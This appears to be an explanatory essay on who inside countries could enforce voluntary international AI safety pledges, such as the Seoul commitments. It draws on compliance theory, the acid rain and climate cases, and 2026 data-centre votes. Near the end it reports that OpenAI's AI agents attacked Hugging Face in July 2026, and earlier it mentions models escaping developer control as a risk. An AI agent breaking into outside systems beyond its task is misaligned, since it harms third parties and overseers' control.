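# Who could enforce international AI safety pledges at home

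## The AI safety pledges and who could enforce them at home

AI safety pledges are public promises by governments and technology companies about how they will handle the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Most come from a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These dangers are severe. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks, or escape its developers' control. Some pledges are loose promises to cooperate. The strictest is a commitment by twenty companies not to build or release a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

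No international body can punish anyone for breaking these pledges, because they have no treaty, inspectorate or court behind them. Any penalty has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from inside the country where the government sits or the company has its headquarters. A **domestic enforcer** is an actor inside a country that can penalize a government or company for breaking an international pledge. The penalty may be legal, as when a state attorney general sues, or it may be lost votes, lost staff, a withdrawn insurance policy or a damaged reputation. Noticing a broken pledge is not enough to make someone an enforcer. A research group that publishes a list of defaulters penalizes them only if customers, voters, investors or officials react to it.

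### What governments promised

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration made at the first summit. The UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the United States, China and Britain among them, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", and to support an international research network. They also accepted that national approaches "may differ", so a government can claim to have kept its word whether it passes a strict AI law or none at all.

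Governments made two sets of promises at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU backed one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. In much of the rest of the declaration, they welcome other initiatives, from the OECD's AI principles to a United Nations resolution (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In a separate ministerial statement that went further, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, or common definitions of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless mitigated, according to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

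The promises about institutes and thresholds are the easiest of these to check. Anyone can see whether a government has set up an institute, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) counts institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada by early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI models, catalogued thresholds in a survey of company policies that it updated in December 2025, but individual companies had written these for themselves.

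The later summits did not make the pledges any stricter. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The Paris summit mattered to developers mainly as a deadline, because they had promised in Seoul to publish certain documents before it opened. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### What developers promised

A **frontier developer** is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such companies made their first joint promises to a national government. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and eight more companies joined that September. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their model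 weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content.

The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of good practices for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code does not fit neatly into either of the two kinds of pledge, because governments wrote it but companies are meant to act on it, and each company decides for itself whether to do so. This is typical of international efforts on AI, many of which rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

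At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments met ten AI companies and business units to discuss safety testing. The UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China among the participants. Around then, four major developers agreed to give Britain's safety institute access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's report, *AI Seoul Summit*, cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to do so. This was an early and fairly clear example of the enforcement problem, because the developers had made a specific promise to a specific government and risked only bad press if they broke it.

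The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are the most detailed of the developer pledges and matter most for enforcement. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), days before the Paris deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not among the twenty.

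The signatories repeated the White House list of 2023 almost item by item, as "best practices". Each also made a new commitment to publish a **safety framework**, a document setting out which risks the developer tests for, the level at which it will act and what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that many governments support, describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

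Under its framework, for example, OpenAI tests a model for, among other things, its ability to help people make biological weapons. If the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI classes it as "High" and promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI classes it as "Critical" and must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

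### What an outsider can check

The Seoul commitments have few operative words. The quotations below follow the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

| Promise | Operative words | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Yes. The document is public or it is not. |
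| Set limits | "thresholds at which severe risks" become "intolerable" | Partly. Anyone can read the thresholds; few can tell whether a model has crossed one. |
| Test models | "Assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" | Partly, through results that the company itself chooses to report. |
| Hold back | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no safeguard would bring its danger under the company's own limit | Barely. A release is visible. The risk judgement behind it is not, and neither is most development. |
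| Resource the work | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | Hardly, without inside information. |
| Report on progress | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" | Partly. Companies may withhold risky or commercially sensitive details. |
| Describe outside involvement | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" take part | Yes, though "none" would be an acceptable answer. |

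The most consequential promise is among the hardest to verify. Under the Seoul text, a company may go ahead if it "assess[es]" that the remaining risk stays below its threshold. The company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and interprets the results. A note at the end of the text adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not say who should do this.

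The promises cover frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That threshold rises as the leading models improve, so a company whose models trail them could argue that it has little to report. The argument is weaker against the duty to publish a framework, which every signatory accepted by name.

### How many have published

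Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, the date of the most recent full count. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Companies published or first announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

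METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows nothing from six of the other eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, which is quite different from what the commitments describe. At least two of the eight seem to have made no progress since. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It records no published framework at Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

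The twelve published frameworks vary a good deal in content. METR checked each for conditions under which the company would halt deployment and, separately, for conditions under which it would halt development. Nine frameworks had the first and eight had the second. Only six companies appear on both of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the signatories had written down when they would do each of the two things that the strictest Seoul promise requires.

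Even a written condition may be too vague to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. This matters because a judge, journalist or shareholder trying to enforce a framework needs to be able to say what the company should have done differently.

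Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public. METR's page of *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision can be useful, since a framework written for the models of 2023 would be of little use now. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, with some making a pause depend on what competitors do. Those are four of the six companies that had both halting conditions in writing. The Seoul promise to hold back contains no exception for competition. The text does not settle whether the four have broken that promise or merely "evolved" within its terms, and no international body has the job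 of deciding.

### A domestic pledge for comparison

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a domestic pledge. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that it is voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

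The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments on auditing, since the Seoul signatories promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It is weaker on the central point, because none of its four layers sets a risk threshold or obliges a company to withhold a model. It also does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies will choose who examines them. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

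The accord now has deadlines. After officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026, the White House said that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Reuters' report, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, says they will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company names one, but may not be able to learn what the auditor finds, because the commitments reported so far give the findings to the board and do not mention the public.

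### Whose home

The Seoul commitments give home governments a privileged place. Companies that cannot publish details are supposed to share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", and a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Of the twenty signatories, eleven have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two in South Korea, two in the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. Britain, which did more than any other country to bring about the pledges, is home to none of the signatories, although Google DeepMind works from London.

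American officials, courts, employees and investors can therefore put pressure on most of the companies that signed, including nearly all of the best-known frontier developers. They have far less influence over Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of these three had published a framework. California and the EU have since turned parts of the pledges into legal duties. Elsewhere, and for everything those laws leave out, enforcement depends on whether someone in the company's home country knows that it has broken a promise and has a reason to act.

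## How domestic groups get international promises kept

Countries keep many international promises that nobody abroad would punish them for breaking. In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, offers one of the best-known explanations. An international agreement creates winners and losers inside each country that signs it, and the winners have their own reasons to want the government to keep its word, whatever other governments do. A **compliance constituency** is a domestic group that gains when a government or company keeps an international promise, and that presses it to do so.

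Dai (2007), in *Compliance mechanisms*, explains compliance through a contest within each country, where some of a government's own citizens lose if it cheats. Earlier theorists mostly looked for enforcement between countries. Pollution that crosses borders is a typical case because it resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in that all countries would be better off if they all cut their emissions, but each does best by leaving the cutting to the others. On that view, a country cheats unless the others can punish it. But Dai observes that even when an international body collects information about who is complying, other states often do nothing with it. The dilemma also doesn't explain why countries that signed the same agreement comply with it to such different degrees.

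### A government that wants to stay in office

In Dai's model, a government that wants to stay in power has signed an agreement and must decide whether to comply. Some citizens gain if it complies and others lose. Each group judges the government based on what the group can find out, and the government considers their likely reactions when it decides.

A domestic group's influence over whether a government keeps an international promise depends on its **electoral leverage** and its **informational status**. Electoral leverage is how much the group can affect the government's chance of staying in office. Informational status is how well it can tell whether the government is keeping its promise. A government has little to fear from a group that lacks either one, such as a well-informed group with no votes to offer or a large group that will never hear of a breach.

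A simplified version of this reasoning, with invented numbers, shows how the two interact. Suppose a government has promised to cut sulphur emissions from power stations and has a 60% chance of re-election if no one holds the matter against it. Power companies and their workers oppose the cuts and can lower that chance by 10 percentage points. They will always know whether the government complies, because they pay for the equipment. Forest owners and anglers want the cuts and can lower the chance by 20 points, but only if they blame the government, and they cannot see how much sulphur the power stations emit.

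| What the forest owners and anglers do | Re-election chance if the government breaks its promise | Re-election chance if it keeps its promise | Better choice for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a breach 30% of the time | 54% | 50% | Break it |
| Notice a breach 80% of the time | 44% | 50% | Keep it |
| Notice a breach 80% of the time, but also blame a government that complied 50% of the time | 44% | 40% | Break it |
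| Notice every breach, but can take off only 8 points | 52% | 50% | Break it |

The top two rows differ only in information. No one has changed their mind about sulphur or gained a vote, but the government now does better by complying. In the next row, the forest owners notice just as many breaches but often blame the government for sulphur that blew in from abroad. A government that will be blamed anyway has less reason to cut sulphur. In the bottom row, information isn't enough, because the group knows everything and still can't outweigh the power companies.

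In the table, the government complies when *L* × (*d* − *f*) is greater than *K*. *L* is the number of points that the supporters of compliance can take off, *d* is the chance that they blame a government that broke its promise, and *f* is the chance that they blame one that kept it. *K* is the number of points that the opponents can take off, and the rule assumes that they always notice. In the second row, *L* × (*d* − *f*) is 20 × 0.8, or 16, and *K* is 10, so the government complies.

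This means international bodies can help even when they have no power to punish. They can measure emissions, publish the results and so move a country from the first row to the second. Dai (2007) argues in *International Institutions and National Policies* that weak institutions can have powerful effects in this way, through campaign groups and voters. The AI summits could influence a reluctant signatory only in this way, and only if someone at home can use the information.

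### Acid rain in Europe

Dai illustrates the model with the acid rain agreements that European countries began making in 1979. Coal and oil release sulphur when they burn, and the sulphur can travel hundreds of miles before it falls as acid in rain, snow or dust. In the late 1960s, Scandinavian scientists argued that pollution from all over Europe was acidifying their lakes. The historian Kaijser writes in *Combatting "Acid Rain"* that most experts then saw air pollution as a local problem that taller chimneys could solve, and that the main polluting countries did not want to spend money protecting distant places.

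Tall chimneys worsened acid rain and also made it harder to address politically. They cleaned the air for voters who lived near the power station, but moved the damage to people abroad, who had no vote in the country that ran it. A Norwegian angler could be certain that British coal had killed his fish and still have no influence over British elections.

The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution set no numerical targets, but it supported a network of monitoring stations. Scientists used the stations' measurements to estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed on its neighbours. These estimates left everyone better informed, but governments reacted to them very differently.

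West Germany changed the most. In the 1970s its government resisted international controls, partly because it doubted that anyone could trace the damage to its causes. *Reversing Course* (Sprinz and Wahl, 1998) describes how the government changed its position after assessing the damage to the country's own forests in the early 1980s. Germans called the damage *Waldsterben*, or forest death. In 1983 the Green party won its first seats in the federal parliament, and the government set strict limits on emissions from large power plants. It then pressed other European countries to do the same.

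Britain, much of whose sulphur blew abroad, moved far more slowly. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, Wetstone and Rosencranz's 1983 survey of national policies, found the two countries far apart. Switzerland and Greece had by then acted on damage that their own citizens could see. Switzerland had tightened its rules on car exhausts out of concern for its forests, and Greece had restricted driving in Athens to save its ancient monuments.

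In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol in Helsinki that required each to cut sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993. Britain did not sign. Every country that joined met the target, but it is unclear how many would have made the cuts anyway. Critics complained that the target was too low to do much for lakes and forests. When governments negotiated a successor in 1994, they dropped the equal cuts, and Germany promised 87% while Greece promised 4%.

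The German case is good evidence that people who suffer harm at home can move a government, but weaker evidence that they made it keep an international promise. Sprinz and Wahl found that Germany had adopted its policy, and partly carried it out, before it began to negotiate the protocols with binding cuts. German voters seem to have forced their government to pass a domestic law, which it then tried to get other countries to adopt. In preliminary results, *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz 1992) also found that the cost of regulation and access to pollution-control technology predicted a country's support for acid rain rules better than international factors did.

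German voters were also acting on a fear that proved exaggerated. The forests did not die on the scale many people had predicted, and scientists still disagree about how much the emission cuts helped. In practice, informational status includes what people believe about a danger as well as what they can measure.

### When people think it is worth organising

In Dai's account, the groups already exist, with fixed interests and a known number of votes. Beth Simmons, another political scientist, asks when people form such groups. Her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) covers treaties on torture, fair trials, and the rights of women and children. Other governments have even less reason to enforce these treaties than those on acid rain, because they lose little when another country's police beat a prisoner, whereas Norway lost fish when Britain burned coal.

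Simmons argues that a ratified treaty can change politics at home. It can put a subject on the government's agenda, give lawyers a new argument in court, and encourage people to mobilize. On her account, people mobilize when the value they place on a right, multiplied by their chance of winning it, is high enough to justify the effort and danger. A treaty can raise both the value and the chance, because people learn from it what they are entitled to and gain allies and legal tools.

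This implies that treaties should matter most in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people organise only when the value of winning times the chance of winning is more than 3. In a stable democracy, campaigners would probably win, but most people already enjoy the right and would gain little, so the result is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. In a stable dictatorship, people would gain a great deal but have almost no hope of winning, so the result is 10 × 0.1 = 1. In a country between the two, people lack the right but can organise and go to court, so the result is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2.

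Simmons's statistics, which compare many countries over several decades, broadly fit the idea that domestic groups get international promises kept. Governments that ratified the Convention against Torture went on to treat prisoners better in countries that were partly democratic or changing from one political system to another, but she found no comparable improvement in stable democracies or stable dictatorships. Ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights was associated with fairer trials, mainly in the same partly democratic or changing countries, and with modest gains in religious freedom. Countries that ratified the convention on women's rights narrowed the gap between girls' and boys' schooling and improved access to contraception. Child labour fell in countries that ratified the convention on children's rights.

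These are correlations, and countries don't ratify treaties at random. A government that is about to reform its prisons has good reason to sign a treaty against torture. Simmons tried to correct for this by first estimating how likely each country was to ratify, using features such as its legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes ratification. This works only if those features have no separate effect on how the country treats people. Her results are the best available support for the claim that promises without outside enforcement can change behaviour. They also suggest the effect is moderate and depends heavily on the country.

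The missing effect in stable democracies could be a problem for AI pledges, since most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in one, but the reason for it does not apply neatly to AI. Citizens of stable democracies had little to gain from a treaty against torture because most of them were already safe from it, whereas they are not already safe from a dangerous AI model. The obstacle is more likely to be that few people feel the danger as their own, which is also the main reason that AI risk fits Dai's model badly.

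### The losers organise too

In both accounts, an international promise helps the people who want it kept. Stephen Chaudoin, a political scientist who studies international institutions, objects that it also mobilizes those who want it broken. Someone at home nearly always benefits from breaking the promise, since otherwise governments would hardly have needed an agreement.

A working paper, as summarised by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, models compliance in two stages. First, an international institution decides whether to announce that a government is breaking the rules. Then a domestic group that favours compliance and one that opposes it decide, at the same time, how hard to fight. The chance that the government complies depends on the first group's effort relative to the second's.

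Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters and opponents of compliance each spend 10, and that the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of total spending, so 50%. If the institution condemns the government and both sides respond by doubling their spending, the chance is still 50%. A journalist who looked only at the supporters would see a campaign twice the size and wrongly conclude that international pressure was working.

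Chaudoin finds that outside pressure matters most when the supporters and opponents of compliance are about equally strong. When one side is much stronger, that side wins with or without outside pressure.

His example is Kenya's 2013 election. The International Criminal Court had charged two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over their parts in the violence that followed the 2007 election. The two had been on opposite sides of that violence, but the charges gave them a shared interest in defying the court, and they ran together and won. Kenyatta's estimated vote was close to what polls had predicted before the charges in areas where he had started out very popular or very unpopular, but he seems to have lost a good deal of support in areas where it had been moderate. The court's action turned some Kenyans against him, but it also created the alliance that outvoted them.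 One election can only illustrate the model, and Kenya's regions differ in many other ways that affect how people vote.

A reader of the Duck of Minerva post replied that groups that benefit from the status quo are usually well organised before any agreement exists, so they can add little effort, whereas their opponents start from almost nothing and can grow a lot. The blogger answered that nobody fights at full strength to defend something that no one is attacking. Both could be right about different cases. An industry that already spends heavily on lobbying may be unable to do much more, while one that has never faced a serious challenge may be able to do a lot more.

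The producers who lose when a government obeys trade rules are often a narrow group with a lot at stake, and politicians may need their support. Electoral competition can therefore push a democracy towards breaking its promises as well as towards keeping them. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, uses electoral competition to explain why democracies vary so much in how well they comply with trade agreements.

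### Four questions to ask about any enforcer

Dai and Simmons wrote about governments, but the strictest AI pledges came from companies, which do not stand for election. Pressure on a company comes instead from threats to its revenue, staff, investment or freedom to operate. Applied to companies in this way, the theories above suggest four questions to ask about anyone who might enforce an AI pledge.

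An enforcer must be able to tell when a company has broken its promise, and to distinguish a breach from an accident that a careful company might also have had. In earlier work on treaty monitoring, Dai treats detecting a violation as the step before enforcement. Judged by how easily a breach can be detected, the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is far easier to enforce than the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

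A group's knowledge helps only if the group gains enough from compliance to act. The power companies in the acid rain example knew more than anyone about sulphur emissions, but they wanted the government to break its promise. A group may also want only partial compliance. For example, a rival developer might want a competitor held to its promises without wanting to be held to its own.

The penalty a domestic group can impose has to be large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh what the company gains by breaking its promise. A developer that expects to earn billions from an early release may accept a week of bad press. A court order that stops the release, or the loss of the engineers who built the model, may deter it more.

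Dai's two variables leave out whether the target can silence the enforcer, and the Kenyan case shows why that matters. After Kenyatta became president, the court's prosecutor withdrew the charges against him for lack of evidence, and complained that his government had obstructed the investigation and that people had intimidated witnesses. A company has milder methods, such as dismissing an employee, cutting off a tester's access to its models, suing a critic, or lobbying for a law that takes away a regulator's powers. An enforcer that relies on the company for its salary, information or legal authority is vulnerable to at least one of these.

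## Why AI risk has few ready-made enforcers

West Germans turned against acid rain when they feared for their own forests, and a prisoner's family has an obvious reason to want its government to respect a treaty against torture. Fewer people have such a personal stake in whether an AI company keeps its safety pledges. The danger is mostly a **diffuse harm**, meaning harm spread so thinly over many people that each has little reason to act against it. A catastrophe could kill people, but beforehand each person faces only a small chance of being one of them.

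### Three dollars each

Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend their interests. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including people who didn't campaign. Each person therefore does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. The temptation to free ride grows with the size of the group, so a few companies with a lot at stake tend to beat millions of people who each have a little at stake.

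Suppose a developer's models carry a 0.1% chance each year of causing the United States a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is about $3 for each of 330 million people. If a safeguard halved the risk and cost the developer $200 million a year, the country would gain $500 million a year, two and a half times the cost. But each American would gain only about $1.50 a year, while the developer would pay the whole $200 million and could save money by spending many millions on lobbying to avoid it.

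Free riding makes this worse, because if the campaign succeeds, an American gets the $1.50 whether or not she joined. If her joining raises the chance of success by one in a million, joining is worth about 0.00015 cents to her.

These figures are invented, and anyone who worries about human extinction will think them far too low. But even with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss, an expected yearly loss of about $3,000 per person, the same campaigner would still gain less than a cent by joining.

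Olson allowed for exceptions. An organisation can offer its members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or legal help. One member may also have so much at stake that it will pay for the whole campaign. A bank that expected to bear 1% of the trillion-dollar loss would gain $5 million a year from the safeguard, enough to justify hiring lobbyists even if nobody else contributed. People also give money and time because they think it is right, as many members of environmental groups do. Olson's argument is therefore a reason to expect too few enforcers rather than none at all.

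### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after sending students to find out how regulators behaved in practice. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he was testing economic theories he thought misguided, chiefly the theory that industries "capture" their regulators. The examples in the table come from Stanford business school teaching slides (Stanford GSB, 2001).

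| | A few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised opponent (closing tax loopholes) |
| Many people pay | Client politics: the winners lobby and few others notice (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion matter more than lobbies (welfare increases) |

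A rule that makes frontier developers pay for safeguards belongs in the top right cell. Wilson argues that such rules can pass, despite the odds, when a politician, journalist or campaigner turns a scandal or disaster into public anger. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the standard example. Keeping a rule in force is harder, because the industry's lawyers remain involved after the public loses interest.

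Wilson's scheme also helps explain why companies made the Seoul commitments so readily. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes it as a way to classify policy changes by whether they spread or concentrate costs and benefits. Signing changed little for the companies at the time, since they wrote their own thresholds and no model had yet crossed them. Enforcing the promise to hold back a model would impose a large cost all at once on one company, which would fight it.

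One remedy is to find someone who would profit from the safeguard. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private interests oppose regulation that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to set another private interest against them. Both sides of a dispute over AI safety would then have money and lawyers.

### Why the victims are hard to find

Human rights treaties and pollution agreements depend heavily on people like a political prisoner's relatives or the residents of a town downwind of a smelter to push for enforcement. The relatives know who was harmed, and the residents, though they may not know which of them will fall ill, know they live in the town and can call a meeting. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a virus, the victims could live anywhere, and none of them could know today that they would be victims. This matters in politics and also in court, where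 **standing**, the legal right to bring a case, usually requires an injury of one's own.

The harm may also be years away. The prisoner is already in a cell and the smoke is already falling on the town, even if some of the illness comes later. A developer that skips a safeguard saves money this year, but the disaster may come under a different government and chief executive. An economist who discounts the future at 5% a year would value a $1 trillion loss in 20 years at about $377 billion today. A politician facing an election in two years may value it at nothing. Some of the victims may not have been born yet, which is why some reformers want institutions to represent future people. This obstacle would matter less if severe AI risks arrived within a few years, as many people in the field expect, because most of the victims would be alive and old enough to vote.

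People disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas they can confirm that someone is in prison or measure the lead in a town's soil. This disagreement matters because the size of the risk affects what a reasonable company should do. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year, so it isn't worth buying. At a risk of 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion and is clearly worth the money. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten, so a developer can refuse the safeguard in good faith, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons are sincere.

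After a disaster, someone would still have to show who caused it. A court can identify the official who ordered an arrest. Investigators can match the metals in a garden to those in a smelter's smoke, especially if the town has only one smelter. But a terrorist who got help from a model would probably also have used textbooks, search engines and other companies' models, so the developer could argue that its model made no difference.

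The most serious obstacle for an enforcer is that a broken promise may leave no sign outside the company. Neighbours can see or smell a smelter that has switched off its filters, and a family notices when a prison refuses a visit, but outsiders can't see a developer cut a safety test short. A clean record doesn't reveal the breach either. If a careless developer runs a 0.1% risk of disaster each year, it has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. If good safeguards halve that risk, a careful developer has about a 99.5% chance.

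Voters who waited for a disaster would therefore blame the careless developer 1% of the time and the careful one 0.5% of the time. By the rule from the acid rain example, a group that could take 20 points from a government would then pose a threat of only 20 × (0.01 − 0.005), or 0.1 of a point, compared with 10 for the power companies. Enforcers need a way to detect broken promises before a catastrophe happens.

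### How climate risk found its constituencies

Climate change is also diffuse, slow and hard to trace to any one company, yet many people press governments to keep their climate promises. Makers of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries earn more when governments cut emissions. People who live near coal-fired power stations get cleaner air straight away, whatever happens to the climate. Farmers and coastal homeowners can point to losses they have already suffered. Environmental groups had members, money and lawyers from earlier fights over rivers and wildlife.

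Climate campaigners have also made some victims easier to identify. An association of older Swiss women argued that heatwaves put women of their age at particular risk, and in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. The court accepted the association's case but found that four individual women lacked standing because they hadn't shown that they were victims themselves.

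AI has rough equivalents of most of these groups, but their interests match the safety pledges less closely.

| Who presses for climate action | Nearest equivalent for AI | Why the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of solar panels, turbines and batteries | Firms that test, audit and secure AI models | A solar company gains when a coal plant closes. An auditor loses a customer when a developer stops work. |
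| People who breathe a power station's smoke | Neighbours of data centres | A quieter building with its own power supply might satisfy them, whatever models it trains. |
| Farmers and homeowners with losses already | Hacked companies, workers who fear for their jobs, families suing over harm to children | Their complaints concern present products and incidents more than catastrophe. |
| Established environmental groups | Trade unions, consumer groups and children's charities | They have members and money, but severe AI risk is rarely their first concern. |

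Climate constituencies have had only partial success, and many countries still miss their targets. AI safety pledges would probably fare worse if they relied on the groups in the middle column as they are now.

### The neighbours of data centres

Neighbours of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have had by far the most success at the ballot box to date. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of the 41. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones.

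Ohio had more of these data-centre ballot measures than any other state. In Trenton, in the south-west of the state, Barry Blankenship began to lead an opposition group after two projects were proposed near his home, and 80% of voters then backed a ban on large data centres in the city. He told WVXU that "we can beat money and we can beat big tech" (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Trenton is about as close as AI politics has come to the town downwind of a smelter, because residents knew that they would be affected, where the building would go and how to stop it.

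Voters who opposed data centres were mostly not voting about dangerous AI models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. In their answers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

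People's stated reasons for opposing data centres may understate how much AI itself bothers them. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, call the buildings one of the few tangible signs of AI development. They quote Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced. He has an interest in reading the vote that way, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides some independent support. Its exit poll found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to them.

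Whatever the voters' motives, a ban on data centres is a poor way to enforce a safety pledge. It restricts a developer that keeps its promises as much as one that breaks them, so it gives neither any more reason to comply. It also mostly affects future projects. WVXU's environment reporter expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned.

### The companies that AI agents broke into

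AI risk gained a prominent corporate victim in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

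Hugging Face had suffered a loss itself and had technical staff and a large audience, so it could raise the alarm on its own. A small business might have taken much longer to notice, or never noticed. Hugging Face also didn't need to know anything about OpenAI's safety framework, because a company can complain of a break-in without showing that anyone broke a pledge. Hacked companies are therefore useful witnesses to one kind of failure, but they have no special reason to check whether a developer has kept its other promises.

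A known victim also gives officials something to act on. In a joint letter, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

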